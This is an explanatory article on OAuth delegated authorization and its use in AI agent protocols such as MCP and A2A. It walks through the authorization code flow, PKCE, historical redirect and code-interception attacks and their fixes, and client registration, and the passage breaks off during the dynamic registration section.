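# Lessons from OAuth for AI Agent and Tool Protocols

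## How delegated authorization works and where agent protocols use it

OAuth is an open standard for delegated authorization, which lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another service without sharing the password. For example, a budgeting app can read a person's bank transactions this way, and a printing site can fetch photographs from a storage service. Since 2025, this kind of authorization has also governed much of what AI agents can access. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, takes its authorization rules from OAuth, whose design attackers have probed for more than fifteen years.

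### The practice OAuth replaced

In the mid-2000s, a site that offered to import a user's contacts typically asked for the user's email password, logged in as the user and copied the address book. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, lists the problems with this. The site had to store the password, usually in readable form, so that it could log in again. It could do anything the user could do for as long as the password remained valid. The user could cut off one site only by changing the password, which also cut off every other site that used it. A break-in at any of these sites exposed the password, and with it any other account where the user had reused it.

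OAuth gives the program its own credential, an access token, which has limited permissions and expires. The user types the password only at the service that already holds the account. That service can then add a second login factor or drop passwords without requiring changes to third-party programs.

OAuth 2.0 still included a mode in which the program collected the user's password and exchanged it for a token. This mode was allowed until January 2025, when Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues prohibited it in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. They argue that even an honest program adds another place where the password can leak, and that it trains people to type passwords where they shouldn't.

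### The four roles

Suppose a user keeps a calendar with an online service and wants an AI assistant to read it. She is the *resource owner*, the person whose data is being requested. The assistant is the *client*, the program that requests access. The *authorization server* logs the user in, asks for her approval and issues tokens. The calendar service's data interface is the *resource server*, which holds the events and accepts those tokens.

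One company often runs both the authorization server and the resource server, sometimes as a single program, and one authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers. The standard mostly doesn't specify how the two servers communicate. In some systems, the resource server checks each token it receives with the authorization server. In others, the token is a signed statement that the resource server can verify on its own.

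OAuth distinguishes clients by whether they can keep a secret. A confidential client, such as a web service running on its own servers, can use a secret to prove its identity to the authorization server. A public client, such as a desktop program, cannot, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract any secret the developer put inside.

An OAuth token shows that somebody approved access. It doesn't establish who is using the application, though people often assume it does. OpenID Connect, a separate standard built on top of OAuth, handles login.

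### One grant, message by message

The authorization code flow is the most important here of OAuth's several ways to obtain a token. Suppose the assistant runs on its maker's machines at assistant.example, the calendar's data is at calendar.example, and the calendar's authorization server is login.example. The maker has already registered the assistant with login.example under the identifier `day-assistant`, along with the address of one callback page. The user asks the assistant to find her a free afternoon.

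The assistant first generates two random values and keeps both. One is called `state`. The other is the code verifier, a string of 43 to 128 characters, from which the assistant computes a code challenge:

code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(code_verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so somebody who sees the challenge cannot work back to the verifier. The assistant then sends the user's browser to the authorization server with this request (line breaks added):

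```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=day-assistant
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &state=n7Qd2xLw
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &scope=calendar.read
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcalendar.example
Host: login.example
```

Apart from the two values that select the type of flow and the hash function, each parameter ties one thing to another:

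| Parameter | What it binds together |
|---|---|
| `client_id` | the request and a client known to the authorization server |
| `redirect_uri` | the code and the address that may receive it |
| `state` | the reply and the browser session that began the request |
| `code_challenge` | the code and the program that holds the verifier |
| `scope` | the token and a set of permissions |
| `resource` | the token and the server that should accept it |

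The authorization server compares the redirect URI with the registered one, character by character. If they differ, it must not send the browser there, and should show the user an error instead. If they match, it logs her in and asks whether `day-assistant` may read her calendar. She approves, and the server sends her browser back to the assistant's callback page with three values attached:

```
code=Xk29sVfQ
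&state=n7Qd2xLw
&iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example
```

The first is the authorization code. The server has recorded the client, redirect URI and code challenge it belongs to, and the draft standard recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes. The `state` value comes back unchanged, so the assistant can check that the reply belongs to a request it made. The `iss` value identifies the authorization server that issued the reply, which matters when a client deals with more than one.

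The code opens nothing by itself. To get a token, the assistant contacts the authorization server directly, without the browser:

```
POST /token
Host: login.example

grant_type=authorization_code
&client_id=day-assistant
&client_secret=(the assistant's secret)
&code=Xk29sVfQ
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcalendar.example
```

The server checks the secret, confirms that it issued this code to this client, hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the first message. This use of a verifier and challenge is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A public client has no secret, so the server relies on the verifier alone. The server issues a token only once per code. If a second valid request arrives with the same code, the server must refuse it and should revoke the token it issued the first time, since somebody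 has evidently copied the code.

Older clients also repeat the redirect URI in this message. OAuth 2.1 drops this step because PKCE serves the same purpose, although the draft's overview of the flow still lists it.

If everything matches, the reply contains the tokens:

```
{
  "access_token": "q8Zr41mTYd",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "Vb60hPzKe2",
  "scope": "calendar.read"
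}
```

The assistant can now ask calendar.example for next week's events by including the line `Authorization: Bearer q8Zr41mTYd` in its request. "Bearer" means the token works for whoever holds it. The resource server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that its audience (the server it was issued for) is calendar.example, and that its scope covers reading.

The authorization server sends a code through the browser instead of the access token because anything that travels through a browser can end up in its history, in server logs or with another program on the same device. The code is short-lived and useless without the verifier. The access token goes straight from the authorization server to the client.

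After an hour the access token expires. The assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the calendar, and receives a new access token with the same permissions or narrower ones. The assistant can repeat this exchange, unseen by the user, until the refresh token expires or she withdraws its access. It then has to start again from the first message.

The draft by Hardt and colleagues also notes that OAuth can change where access decisions happen. Before OAuth, a resource server would typically evaluate its access policies on every call. With OAuth, the authorization server can evaluate them once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This is efficient, but it means that the token reflects a judgement about the client as it appeared when the token was created.

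### From OAuth 1.0 to the OAuth 2.1 draft

OAuth began in late 2006, when developers around Twitter and the bookmarking site Ma.gnolia found that there was no open standard for granting access to a programming interface. They released OAuth Core 1.0 in October 2007. Version 1.0a fixed a flaw in the authorization flow in 2009, and in April 2010 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published the protocol as RFC 5849.

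OAuth 2.0 followed in October 2012, with RFC 6749 defining the framework and RFC 6750 covering bearer tokens. It was incompatible with version 1.0, which required clients to sign their requests cryptographically. Version 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on encrypted connections to keep tokens secret. This choice was disputed enough that the lead author, Eran Hammer, took his name off the specification.

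RFC 9700, the best-practice document published in January 2025, revised OAuth's security advice after a decade of use. Lodderstedt and colleagues give several reasons for the revision. Attackers were still exploiting weaknesses that earlier guidance had described. OAuth had spread to banking, health and government services, where more was at stake than its designers had considered. Browsers had changed how they handled redirects, which undermined one of the original flows. Clients had also begun to connect to servers that their developers didn't know about in advance.

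OAuth 2.1 is meant to combine these corrections in a single document that replaces RFC 6749 and RFC 6750. It makes PKCE the default and requires exact matching of redirect URIs. It omits the password mode and the "implicit" flow, which sent access tokens through the browser. A public client's refresh token must either work only once or work only with a key that the client holds.

Agent protocols that cite OAuth 2.1 are citing a draft that can still change. The editors issued version 17 in the autumn of 2026, and the working group's page for the draft by Hardt and colleagues lists December 2026 as the target for submitting it to the steering group that approves IETF standards.

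### MCP and A2A

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. According to a history of the protocol by AI Engineer, the aim was to spare developers from writing a separate integration for every data source. A developer wraps a service once as an MCP server, and any compatible AI application can then use it. The server offers tools (functions that a model can call), data and ready-made prompts.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was designed for a single desktop application talking to a program on the same computer. Such a program runs with the user's rights and needs no OAuth, which largely explains why the first version of MCP had none. Servers reached over the internet came later. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026, downloads of MCP's development kits had reached more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the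 year. Automated builds inflate such figures. The same announcement counts over 950 servers in the directory for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which better indicates how many services an ordinary user could now connect.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, covers a different connection, in which one agent hands a task to another that a different organisation may operate. Google introduced it in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its skills and the forms of authentication it accepts. A card can list OAuth among these, and A2A leaves the calling agent to obtain the credential. In OAuth's terms, the calling agent is the client and the receiving agent is the resource server. MCP prescribes far more, so most of the detail about agents and OAuth concerns MCP.

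MCP's terms overlap awkwardly with OAuth's. The architecture page of Model Context Protocol (2025) describes a *host*, the application the user sees, which can run several *clients*, each connected to one *server*. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* maps the MCP client to the OAuth client and the MCP server to the resource server. The user remains the resource owner. The authorization server is a separate role, which the MCP server's operator may fill or leave to another party, such as a company's central login system. One host can therefore run a dozen MCP clients and still appear from outside as a single OAuth client connected to a dozen servers.

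In the calendar example, the assistant already knew where to go for approval and a token, but MCP does not require this. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company file store it has never contacted. The assistant first sends its request without a token. The file store refuses with the web's standard "401 Unauthorized" reply, which includes a pointer to a small metadata file. That file names the authorization servers the store trusts. The assistant picks one and fetches a second file, which lists the addresses for approval and for tokens. It still needs an identifier that the authorization server will accept, and MCP allows three ways of getting one. The code flow then runs much as described above, and the assistant repeats its first request with a token attached.

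MCP is stricter than OAuth in general in some ways. The client must include the `resource` parameter in both the authorization request and the token request, even if the authorization server doesn't support it. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different audience. The client must send the token with every request and never put it in a web address.

But authorization as a whole is optional in MCP, so a server with no access control can still conform. Servers reached over the web "should" follow the authorization rules if they support authorization, and "should" in standards documents allows exceptions. Local servers should not follow these rules, and instead take their credentials from the computer's environment.

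The maintainers have issued five dated revisions. The changelogs, beginning with the one from Model Context Protocol (2025) for March of that year, give this sequence for authorization:

- 2024-11-05: no authorization framework.
- 2025-03-26: a first framework, based on OAuth 2.1.
- 2025-06-18: the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) classes MCP servers as resource servers, has them point to a separate authorization server, and requires clients to name the server each token is for.
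- 2025-11-25: the changelog from Model Context Protocol recommends client ID metadata documents, files at a web address that describe a client and serve as its identifier, and lets clients request permissions in stages.
- 2026-07-28: Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* has clients check the `iss` value whenever it is present and keep credentials separate for each authorization server. It also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which a program registers itself.

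The July revision is still current. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) described it as current in September, and at the end of October the draft of the next revision on the official Model Context Protocol site contained no substantive changes to authorization.

The two standards now differ slightly. MCP's July text refers implementers to draft 13 of OAuth 2.1. Draft 16, the latest, made it mandatory for authorization servers to send `iss`, while MCP only recommends it, though a future revision is expected to require it. An authorization server can therefore comply fully with MCP's text without meeting the latest OAuth draft.

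### What changes when the client is an agent

Agents first encounter servers at run time, whereas OAuth originally assumed fixed relationships. As Lodderstedt and colleagues describe it, a developer wrote the servers' addresses into the client before shipping it, and trust between the parties was based on those addresses. That model was already weakening before agents arrived, because clients such as email programs have to work with whichever provider the user has chosen. MCP makes this the normal case. According to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this "single-client, many-server" pattern makes one known class of attack more prevalent than elsewhere.

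Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that somebody configures the servers first, and the agent then decides which of them to use for a given request. Companies can also have an administrator approve connections for all staff. But the assistant's developers no longer know in advance which servers it will connect to. They and the operators of the calendar's authorization server may never have heard of each other, so the software has to settle questions of identity that a contract or a registration form once settled.

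MCP servers also often stand between the user and some other service. In the calendar example, the assistant talked directly to the company that held the events. Suppose instead that a small firm runs an MCP server that translates the assistant's requests into calls on the calendar company's interface. There are now two grants, one giving the assistant a token for the firm's server and the other giving that server a token for the calendar. The firm's server acts as a resource server to the assistant and as a client to the calendar company. MCP forbids using a single token for the whole chain, because a server must not accept or forward tokens issued for anyone else. Dissanayaka has the file store follow the same rule, obtaining a new credential when it needs a storage or search service of its own. The rule limits the damage from a stolen token. It also means that the calendar company sees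 the small firm as its client and may not know that an assistant is behind a request, or which one.

An agent also keeps working after the user has left. OAuth already allows this through refresh tokens, which let a client act without asking again, so a backup program may run every night for years on one approval. But the backup program does the same thing each night, and the person who approved it could know roughly what that was. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, in response to what it reads. Its hundredth call may be one that nobody had in mind when the user consented, yet the token will be just as valid for that call as for the first. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth's approval of a grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

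The user's absence also gives developers a reason to request broader permissions. When an MCP client lacks a permission, the server can name what is missing, and a client acting for a user should then request it from the authorization server. This usually requires a person to approve the request in a browser. An agent working overnight with permission to read a calendar but not add events would have to wait for that approval. Its developers can avoid the wait by requesting write access at the start, in case a task needs it.

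## Redirect attacks on the authorization code and their repair

During the first half of the authorization code flow, the client and the authorization server communicate only through the user's browser. Encryption protects the browser's connection to each of them, but every message is readable inside the browser, and neither side controls what else happens there.

An attacker can exploit this in several ways. A link in an email or an advertisement can make a user's browser load any address with any parameters the attacker chooses. The attacker can also start a flow in his own browser and edit the messages that pass through it. Codes also travel in ordinary web addresses, which browsers store in their history and sometimes disclose to other sites. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore ask implementers to assume that attackers can lure users to any address at any time, and that some can read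 the authorization server's reply.

### Session fixation in OAuth 1.0

In OAuth 1.0, the client first obtained a *request token*, a temporary identifier for one request for access, and sent the user's browser to the service's approval page with the token in the URL. After the user approved, the client exchanged the same request token for an access token. The approval page sent back no authorization code or other new secret, so the client had no evidence that the person who approved the request was the person who had started it.

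CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) reproduces the advisory that described the resulting attack. The attacker logs into his own account at an honest client and starts connecting it to a service, such as one that stores photos. He saves the address of the approval page instead of opening it, and later persuades a victim to open it. She sees the service's real approval page with a request from a real client. If she approves, the attacker returns to the client with the saved request token and completes the flow, which gives his account at the client access to her photos.

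The victim had no way to notice the attack. According to the advisory text in Liquidmatrix Security Digest (2009), the client's usual protection against forged requests didn't help either. The attacker was using his own account at the client, so he didn't need to forge a request to it.

Dossy (2009), in *Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1*, recalled warning the OAuth mailing list on 17 April 2009 that the callback address was unsigned and open to replay. Twitter took its OAuth service offline on 20 April, and the advisory followed on 23 April. Willison (2009), in *23rd April 2009*, called the flaw "a show-stopper" and advised readers not to start an OAuth flow from an untrusted location. Twitter developer Matt Sanford announced that the restored service used shorter-lived request tokens and ignored any callback address in the request. It sent users only to the address the client had registered.

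The permanent fix came in June with version 1.0a, which Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol*, documented for the IETF. It made two changes:

- The client states its callback address in its first, signed request to the service, where an attacker cannot alter it.
- After approval, the service sends an unguessable verification code to that address through the user's browser. The client must present this code to get an access token.

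An attacker who repeats the 2009 attack still holds the request token, but the victim's browser receives the verification code and passes it to the client. If the callback address were not signed, the attacker could have the code sent to himself.

The repair still depended on the client to check that the returning browser was the one it had redirected. The victim's browser delivers a valid verification code to the client, and if the client assigns the new access to the account that began the request, the attacker gets that access. Nat Sakimura, later an editor of the PKCE standard, objected at the time that the proposed fixes were "just patching a hole". He thought the underlying problem was that the two sites might be dealing with different people and treating them as the same person.

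Adoption of OAuth 1.0a also took time. In January 2010, Hedlund asked why Twitter's documentation still pointed developers to OAuth 1.0 (*Confused about OAuth 1.0 vs 1.0a and Twitter API docs*). None of the other code examples he had checked supported the verification code.

### Forged callbacks and the `state` parameter

The authorization code in OAuth 2.0 serves much the same purpose as the verification code in OAuth 1.0a. Both codes reach the client only through the browser, after the user approves the request, and in both cases the client must still check whose browser has returned.

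Suppose an attacker connects his own calendar to the assistant at assistant.example. He approves the request but stops his browser before it delivers the code. He then gets the victim's browser, which is logged in to the assistant, to load this address:

```
https://assistant.example/callback?code=(the attacker's code)
```

The assistant redeems the code and attaches the attacker's calendar to the victim's account. When she asks the assistant to add a medical appointment, the attacker can read it. If a site uses the same kind of connection for login, he may be able to log in as her. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker makes the victim's browser send a request she didn't intend.

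The `state` value from the calendar example prevents this. The client keeps it with the user's browser session, and the attacker cannot guess the value his forged callback would need.

In August 2011, while the IETF was still drafting OAuth 2.0, the working group argued about whether to make the `state` parameter mandatory. Anthony Nadalin of Microsoft proposed text requiring it, but the draft's editor, Eran Hammer-Lahav (later Eran Hammer), refused. In *Auth Code Swap Attack*, Hammer-Lahav (2011) argued that requiring the parameter without specifying how to use it "accomplishes nothing". He preferred to require protection against forged callbacks and leave the method open. Nadalin answered that an optional parameter would not fix the problem, because "people will get this wrong and have."

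The published standard, Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), only recommended `state`. Nadalin was right about developers, since Lodderstedt and colleagues found in 2025 that many clients still did not use or check the value properly. That finding also supports Hammer-Lahav's objection. Only the client can compare the value it sent with the value it received, and an authorization server cannot detect whether it does so or acts on the result. Making `state` mandatory would have put it in every request but would not have ensured that clients checked it.

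RFC 9700, the best-practice document by Lodderstedt and colleagues, requires clients to protect against forged callbacks and accepts three methods. A client can use a one-time `state` value tied to the browser, the equivalent `nonce` value in OpenID Connect, or PKCE if it has confirmed that the server supports it. PKCE has the advantage that the authorization server does the checking.

### Loose matching and open redirectors

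The `state` check protects a client from accepting a code it shouldn't, but it doesn't stop a user's code from being sent to the wrong address. Preventing that depends on how the authorization server checks the redirect URI.

OAuth 2.0 required an exact comparison only if the client had registered its full redirect address. Hardt recommended full registration but allowed servers to register just the scheme, host and path, and the client could then vary the rest. Some confidential clients did not have to register an address at all. Many authorization servers went further and let clients register patterns instead of full addresses.

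Lodderstedt and colleagues show how a pattern can fail. Transferred to the calendar example, suppose the assistant's maker registers `https://*.assistant.example/*`, intending to cover all its subdomains. A careless server may read the asterisk as "any characters" and accept this address:

```
https://attacker.example/.assistant.example
```

The browser would treat this redirect URI as a page on attacker.example. The attacker sends the victim a link to login.example that contains the assistant's real identifier and this URI. She sees a real approval page for an assistant she knows, and if she approves, her authorization code goes to the attacker. Some servers approve returning clients automatically, and then she only has to open the link.

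Handling the asterisk correctly doesn't fully solve this. Companies often leave old subdomains pointing at hosting accounts they have cancelled. An attacker who opens an account under the same name at the hosting company controls that subdomain, which the pattern still matches. Bradley (2015), in *redircet_uri matching algorithm*, attributed "a significant number of security problems in the wild" to servers that did not enforce exact matching.

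Even when the code or token arrives at the client's own site, it may not stay there. An *open redirector* is a page that forwards the browser to whatever address a parameter contains. Sites build them to return people to the page they wanted before logging in, for example. Suppose the assistant's callback page has such a feature and the authorization server ignores differences in the query part of the address. The attacker can then request this redirect URI:

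```
https://assistant.example/callback?redirect_to=https://attacker.example
```

The server recognises the beginning of the address and sends the browser there, and the assistant's own page forwards it to the attacker.

What the attacker receives depends on the flow. A code travels in the query part of an address, which a redirector doesn't necessarily copy to the next address. OAuth 2.0's implicit flow instead put an access token in the *fragment*, the part after the `#` sign. When a browser follows a redirect to an address without a fragment, it reattaches the old one, so the token goes to attacker.example automatically.

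In May 2014, Wang Jing, a doctoral student in Singapore, publicised this combination of loose matching and open redirectors as "covert redirect". Press reports described it as a major new flaw in OAuth. Security specialists objected that they had known about the technique for years, and blamed websites that ran open redirectors and providers that matched loosely. The technique was not new, but the standard had permitted loose matching, so a provider could follow the standard and still expose users to a mistake on a client's website.

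RFC 9700 requires authorization servers to compare redirect URIs character by character and forbids clients from running open redirectors. The only exception to exact matching is the port number in a localhost address, for programs that receive the reply on the user's own computer. Developers who used the URI's query string to store information such as which page to show next can put it in `state` instead, provided they protect it against tampering.

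### Tokens in addresses and the implicit flow

The implicit flow served programs that ran entirely inside a web page. The authorization server returned the access token in the URL fragment, without a code to exchange. Browsers don't send fragments to web servers, so in principle only scripts on the client's page could read the token.

Tokens leaked in several ways. The address containing the token could remain in the browser's history. Any script on the callback page could read it, including those from advertising and analytics companies, so Hardt advised clients to keep such scripts off the page. Browser bugs could also expose credentials. Dark Reading reported an attack on Facebook in which the researcher Egor Homakov exploited a Chrome bug to obtain credentials for any client the user had previously approved.

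Codes can also leak through the `Referer` header. When a page loads an image from another site, or the user follows a link to one, the browser may send that site the page's address in this header. If this happens on the callback page, the other site receives the code and the `state` value. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend keeping outside content and links off the page and sending `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer`, which tells the browser to omit the header. They also mention a Chromium bug, since fixed, that disclosed URL fragments in the same header.

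A leaked code does less harm than a leaked access token. The code works only once, and the client has usually redeemed it by the time someone finds it in the browser's history. If an attacker redeems it first, the client's own attempt should lead the server to revoke the attacker's token, although the attacker may already have copied the data. With a leaked access token, there is no second exchange to reveal the theft.

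Clients using the implicit flow also could not recognise a stolen token. An attacker could begin a flow in his own browser and replace the token in the reply with somebody else's. The reply still contained the right `state` value, and plain OAuth did not tie the token to that request.

RFC 9700 says clients "should not" use the implicit flow unless they have prevented both the leaks and this substitution. It also forbids unencrypted callback addresses, again except for local ones. In 2012 the standard recommended encryption for callbacks but did not require it, because Hardt explained that it was still "a significant hurdle for many client developers".

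### Intercepted codes and PKCE

Exact matching did not fully protect phone apps. An app often receives its code at an address with a private prefix, such as `dayassistant://callback`. The phone's operating system opens whichever app has claimed that prefix, and some systems let more than one app claim it. A malicious app that claims the same prefix can therefore receive the code even when the authorization server sends it to the correct address.

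The malicious app then needs only the client identifier, which is the same in every copy of the real app. A secret inside the app wouldn't help, since anyone can extract it. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015) reported in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* that attackers were already using this attack. App developers couldn't use earlier advice because it relied on each installed copy having its own secret or callback address.

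PKCE has the app create a fresh secret for each request. The values in the earlier calendar example come from the standard's own worked example. The client generates 32 random bytes, which is 256 bits. The BASE64URL encoding stores six bits per character, so the verifier has 43 characters. The client hashes those characters and encodes the result in the same way:

```
random bytes     116, 24, 223, 180, ... 132, 141, 121
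code_verifier    dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
SHA-256 hash     19, 211, 30, 150, ... 112, 249, 195
code_challenge   E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

A malicious app that has intercepted the code must also supply a verifier for which BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier)) equals the challenge the server stored. The real verifier never passed through the browser, and guessing it means searching about 2^256 possibilities. Seeing the challenge wouldn't help, because nobody can reverse the hash. The server therefore refuses to exchange the intercepted code for a token.

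PKCE has a second method, called "plain", in which the challenge is simply the verifier:

code_challenge = code_verifier

With the "plain" method, the client's request contains the verifier itself, so the code is protected only from someone who can see the server's reply but not the request. Some operating systems had exposed these requests in their logs. Sakimura and colleagues kept "plain" for existing deployments and for devices that couldn't compute the hash, and made it the default when a request doesn't state a method. RFC 9700 tells clients to use a method that doesn't reveal the verifier, and S256, which hashes it, is the only such method available.

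The protection also disappears if the server accepts a request with no challenge. The 2015 standard allowed servers to do so, for the sake of older clients. If a client sends no challenge, its code works for anyone who intercepts it and knows the client identifier. A client that does send one can still be vulnerable to a *downgrade attack*, in which the attacker removes the challenge from a request of his own. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the steps, given here for the calendar example:

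1. The user starts connecting her calendar. The assistant creates a verifier for her session, sends the matching challenge and waits for her browser to return.
2. On his own device, the attacker starts connecting his own calendar to the same assistant. He deletes `code_challenge` from the request before it reaches the authorization server.
3. The server supports PKCE but doesn't insist on it. It issues a code for the attacker's calendar with no challenge on record.
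4. The attacker gets the user's browser to load the assistant's callback address with his code.
5. The assistant sends this code to the server with the verifier from the user's session. The server has no challenge to compare it with, ignores the verifier and issues a token for the attacker's calendar.

The result is the same forged callback attack as before. A `state` check would stop it, but the assistant's developers may have left that out because they expected PKCE to provide the same protection. The server can detect the attack because an honest client that sends a verifier will have sent a challenge earlier. RFC 9700 therefore requires servers to reject any token request that has a verifier if the authorization request had no challenge. A server that requires PKCE for every request gets the same protection without a special rule.

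#### Why websites need it too

PKCE is useful even for a website with a client secret. An attacker who steals one of the website's codes cannot redeem it himself, but he can get the website to do it. He starts a flow at the website in his own browser and replaces the code in the reply with the stolen one. The `state` value is correct because the session is his. The website submits the stolen code with its secret, and the attacker's account then shows the victim's data.

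OAuth 2.0 had a partial defence against this *code injection*. The client had to repeat the redirect URI when it exchanged the code, so that the server could detect a code stolen through a tampered URI. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that providers "very often" skipped the check, perhaps because its purpose was not obvious from the specification. With PKCE, the exchange fails because the website sends the verifier from the attacker's session, while the code is tied to the challenge from the victim's session. RFC 9700 requires PKCE for public clients, recommends it for confidential clients, and requires every authorization server to support it.

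Exact redirect matching is still necessary with PKCE. PKCE ties a code to whoever created the authorization request, and an attacker exploiting loose matching creates that request himself. He can generate his own verifier, put the matching challenge in the link he sends to the victim, and redeem the code when it reaches his server. If the client is a website with a secret, he can copy the challenge from his own session there into the link, then inject the victim's code into that session. PKCE also doesn't help if a client that uses several authorization servers sends the code and verifier to the wrong one.

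### PKCE in agent protocols

MCP had PKCE from its first authorization framework. The version that Model Context Protocol (2025) published that March already used it in its basic example, a flow for public clients. The July 2026 requirements, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), go beyond RFC 9700 in some places:

| | OAuth 2.0 (2012) | RFC 9700 (2025) | MCP (July 2026) |
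|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect matching | Exact only for fully registered addresses | Exact, except for local port numbers | Exact |
| Encrypted callback | Recommended | Required, except for local addresses | Required, except for `localhost` |
| `state` | Recommended | Required unless PKCE or a nonce replaces it | Recommended |
| Implicit flow | Allowed | Discouraged | Absent from OAuth 2.1, which MCP follows |
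| PKCE | Not yet available | Required for public clients | Required for all clients |
| "Plain" method | Not yet available | Discouraged | Only for clients that cannot use S256 |

MCP also requires the client to confirm that the authorization server supports PKCE before it starts. The client must look for the field `code_challenge_methods_supported` in the server's metadata file and stop if it is missing. A server that doesn't support PKCE ignores the extra parameters and returns a normal token, so without this check the client couldn't detect the problem. In 2015, Sakimura and colleagues wrote that clients should send the parameters to every server and didn't need to find out whether it supported PKCE.

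This is a sensible change for agents, which often connect to servers their developers have never tested. Some companies have adopted the rule or a close version of it. Notion's *build mcp client*, a guide for developers who connect to its server, treats PKCE as mandatory. Narrative's *mcp connection unsupported pkce* documents the error its agent platform returns when a server's list of PKCE methods omits S256. Other clients have assumed that S256 works when the field is absent, which violates the specification.

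The field also shows only that the server can check an S256 challenge, not that it refuses requests without one. This matters because MCP only recommends `state`. The official Model Context Protocol site describes a record that the client keeps for each request, with the verifier and "the `state` value, if used". RFC 9700 allows clients to rely on PKCE alone in this way. But the downgrade attack requires a client that doesn't use `state`, so the safety of such a client depends on a server check that it cannot confirm from the metadata. Sending and checking `state` takes a developer little work and removes this dependence. Model Context Protocol's draft of the next revision still only recommends it.

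#### Agents on the user's own computer

PKCE matters most for agents that run on a desktop or from the command line. Such an agent usually opens the user's browser for approval and listens for the reply at a `localhost` address, which always refers to the computer running the browser. MCP requires callbacks to use either `localhost` or HTTPS, which rules out the private prefixes that phone apps used. But a `localhost` address has a similar weakness, because another program on the same computer may be able to listen there instead.

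A website has more protection than a desktop agent. Its registered callback address is on a domain it controls, so an attacker has to divert the code or break into the site. Its client secret stays on its own servers, and PKCE adds another barrier. A desktop agent has no useful secret, and its callback address is the same on every computer except for the port number, which the server ignores. Once another program has obtained the code, only the PKCE verifier stops it from getting a token.

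Other programs on the computer are a realistic concern for these agents because people often install local MCP servers from many authors alongside them. PKCE protects against a program that can intercept the reply but cannot read the agent's memory or files. A program with full access to the user's account on the computer could take the stored tokens directly, without needing the code.

Even a less powerful program can start its own flow by using the agent's public identifier, creating its own verifier and asking the user to approve what looks like a request from the agent. PKCE does not prevent this, because it only checks that the program redeeming the code is the one that requested it, which is true here. The Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to show the redirect URI's hostname on the approval page and recommends an extra warning if a client has only `localhost` redirect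 URIs. But the hostname will be `localhost` for both the real agent and the impostor, so the user cannot use it to tell them apart.

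## Registering clients the server has never met

Exact redirect matching protects a user only if the address on record is the right one. The server records that address during *registration*, the step that makes a client known to an authorization server. Registration ties a `client_id` to the name and logo shown to the user on the approval page, and to the redirect URIs that may receive codes. If an attacker can register a client with his own address, the server will match that address exactly and send him the code.

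OAuth needs the client identifier because the flow starts in the user's browser, where a client can't prove who it is. Richer and Parecki (2025) point out in *Pushed Client Registration* that the client first identifies itself without authentication, and that any later authentication depends on that identifier. The approval page is therefore no more reliable than the client's registration.

### Registration by hand

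OAuth's designers assumed that a person would register each client. Parecki (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*. A developer opens an account with the service, enters the app's name, logo and redirect URIs, and receives a `client_id`. The service then knows who is responsible for the client, and it can review the app before approving it and disable it later.

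The review was not always strict. In May 2017 a worm spread through Gmail using an app that its author had registered with Google under the name "Google Docs". But Google could remove the app's registration, and it stopped the worm within about an hour.

Manual registration suits a company such as Google or Salesforce, which can require every developer to sign up before using its interface. It depends on the developer choosing which services the app will work with, but in MCP the user often chooses, by pasting a server's address into an assistant. Registering 500 assistants with 10,000 authorization servers each would take five million registrations, and some of the servers wouldn't exist yet when the assistants shipped. The user could register the assistant herself, but she would have to open a developer account with her calendar company and copy an identifier into the assistant's settings.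 Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) makes manual registration by the user the last resort.

### Dynamic client registration

RFC 7591, by Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, lets the program fill in the form itself. In the calendar example, the assistant finds the registration address in login.example's metadata file and sends this request:

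```
POST /register
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "client_name": "Day Assistant",
  "logo_uri": "https://assistant.example/logo.png",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  "grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "client_secret_post"
}
```

The server checks the request against its own policy. It can refuse the registration or replace some of the values. If it accepts, it creates a record and replies with the new identifier, a secret if the client can keep one, and everything it has recorded:

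```
{
  "client_id": "s6BhdRkqt3",
  "client_secret": "cf136dc3c1fc93f31185e5885805d",
  "client_secret_expires_at": 0,
  "client_name": "Day Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"],
  ...
}
```

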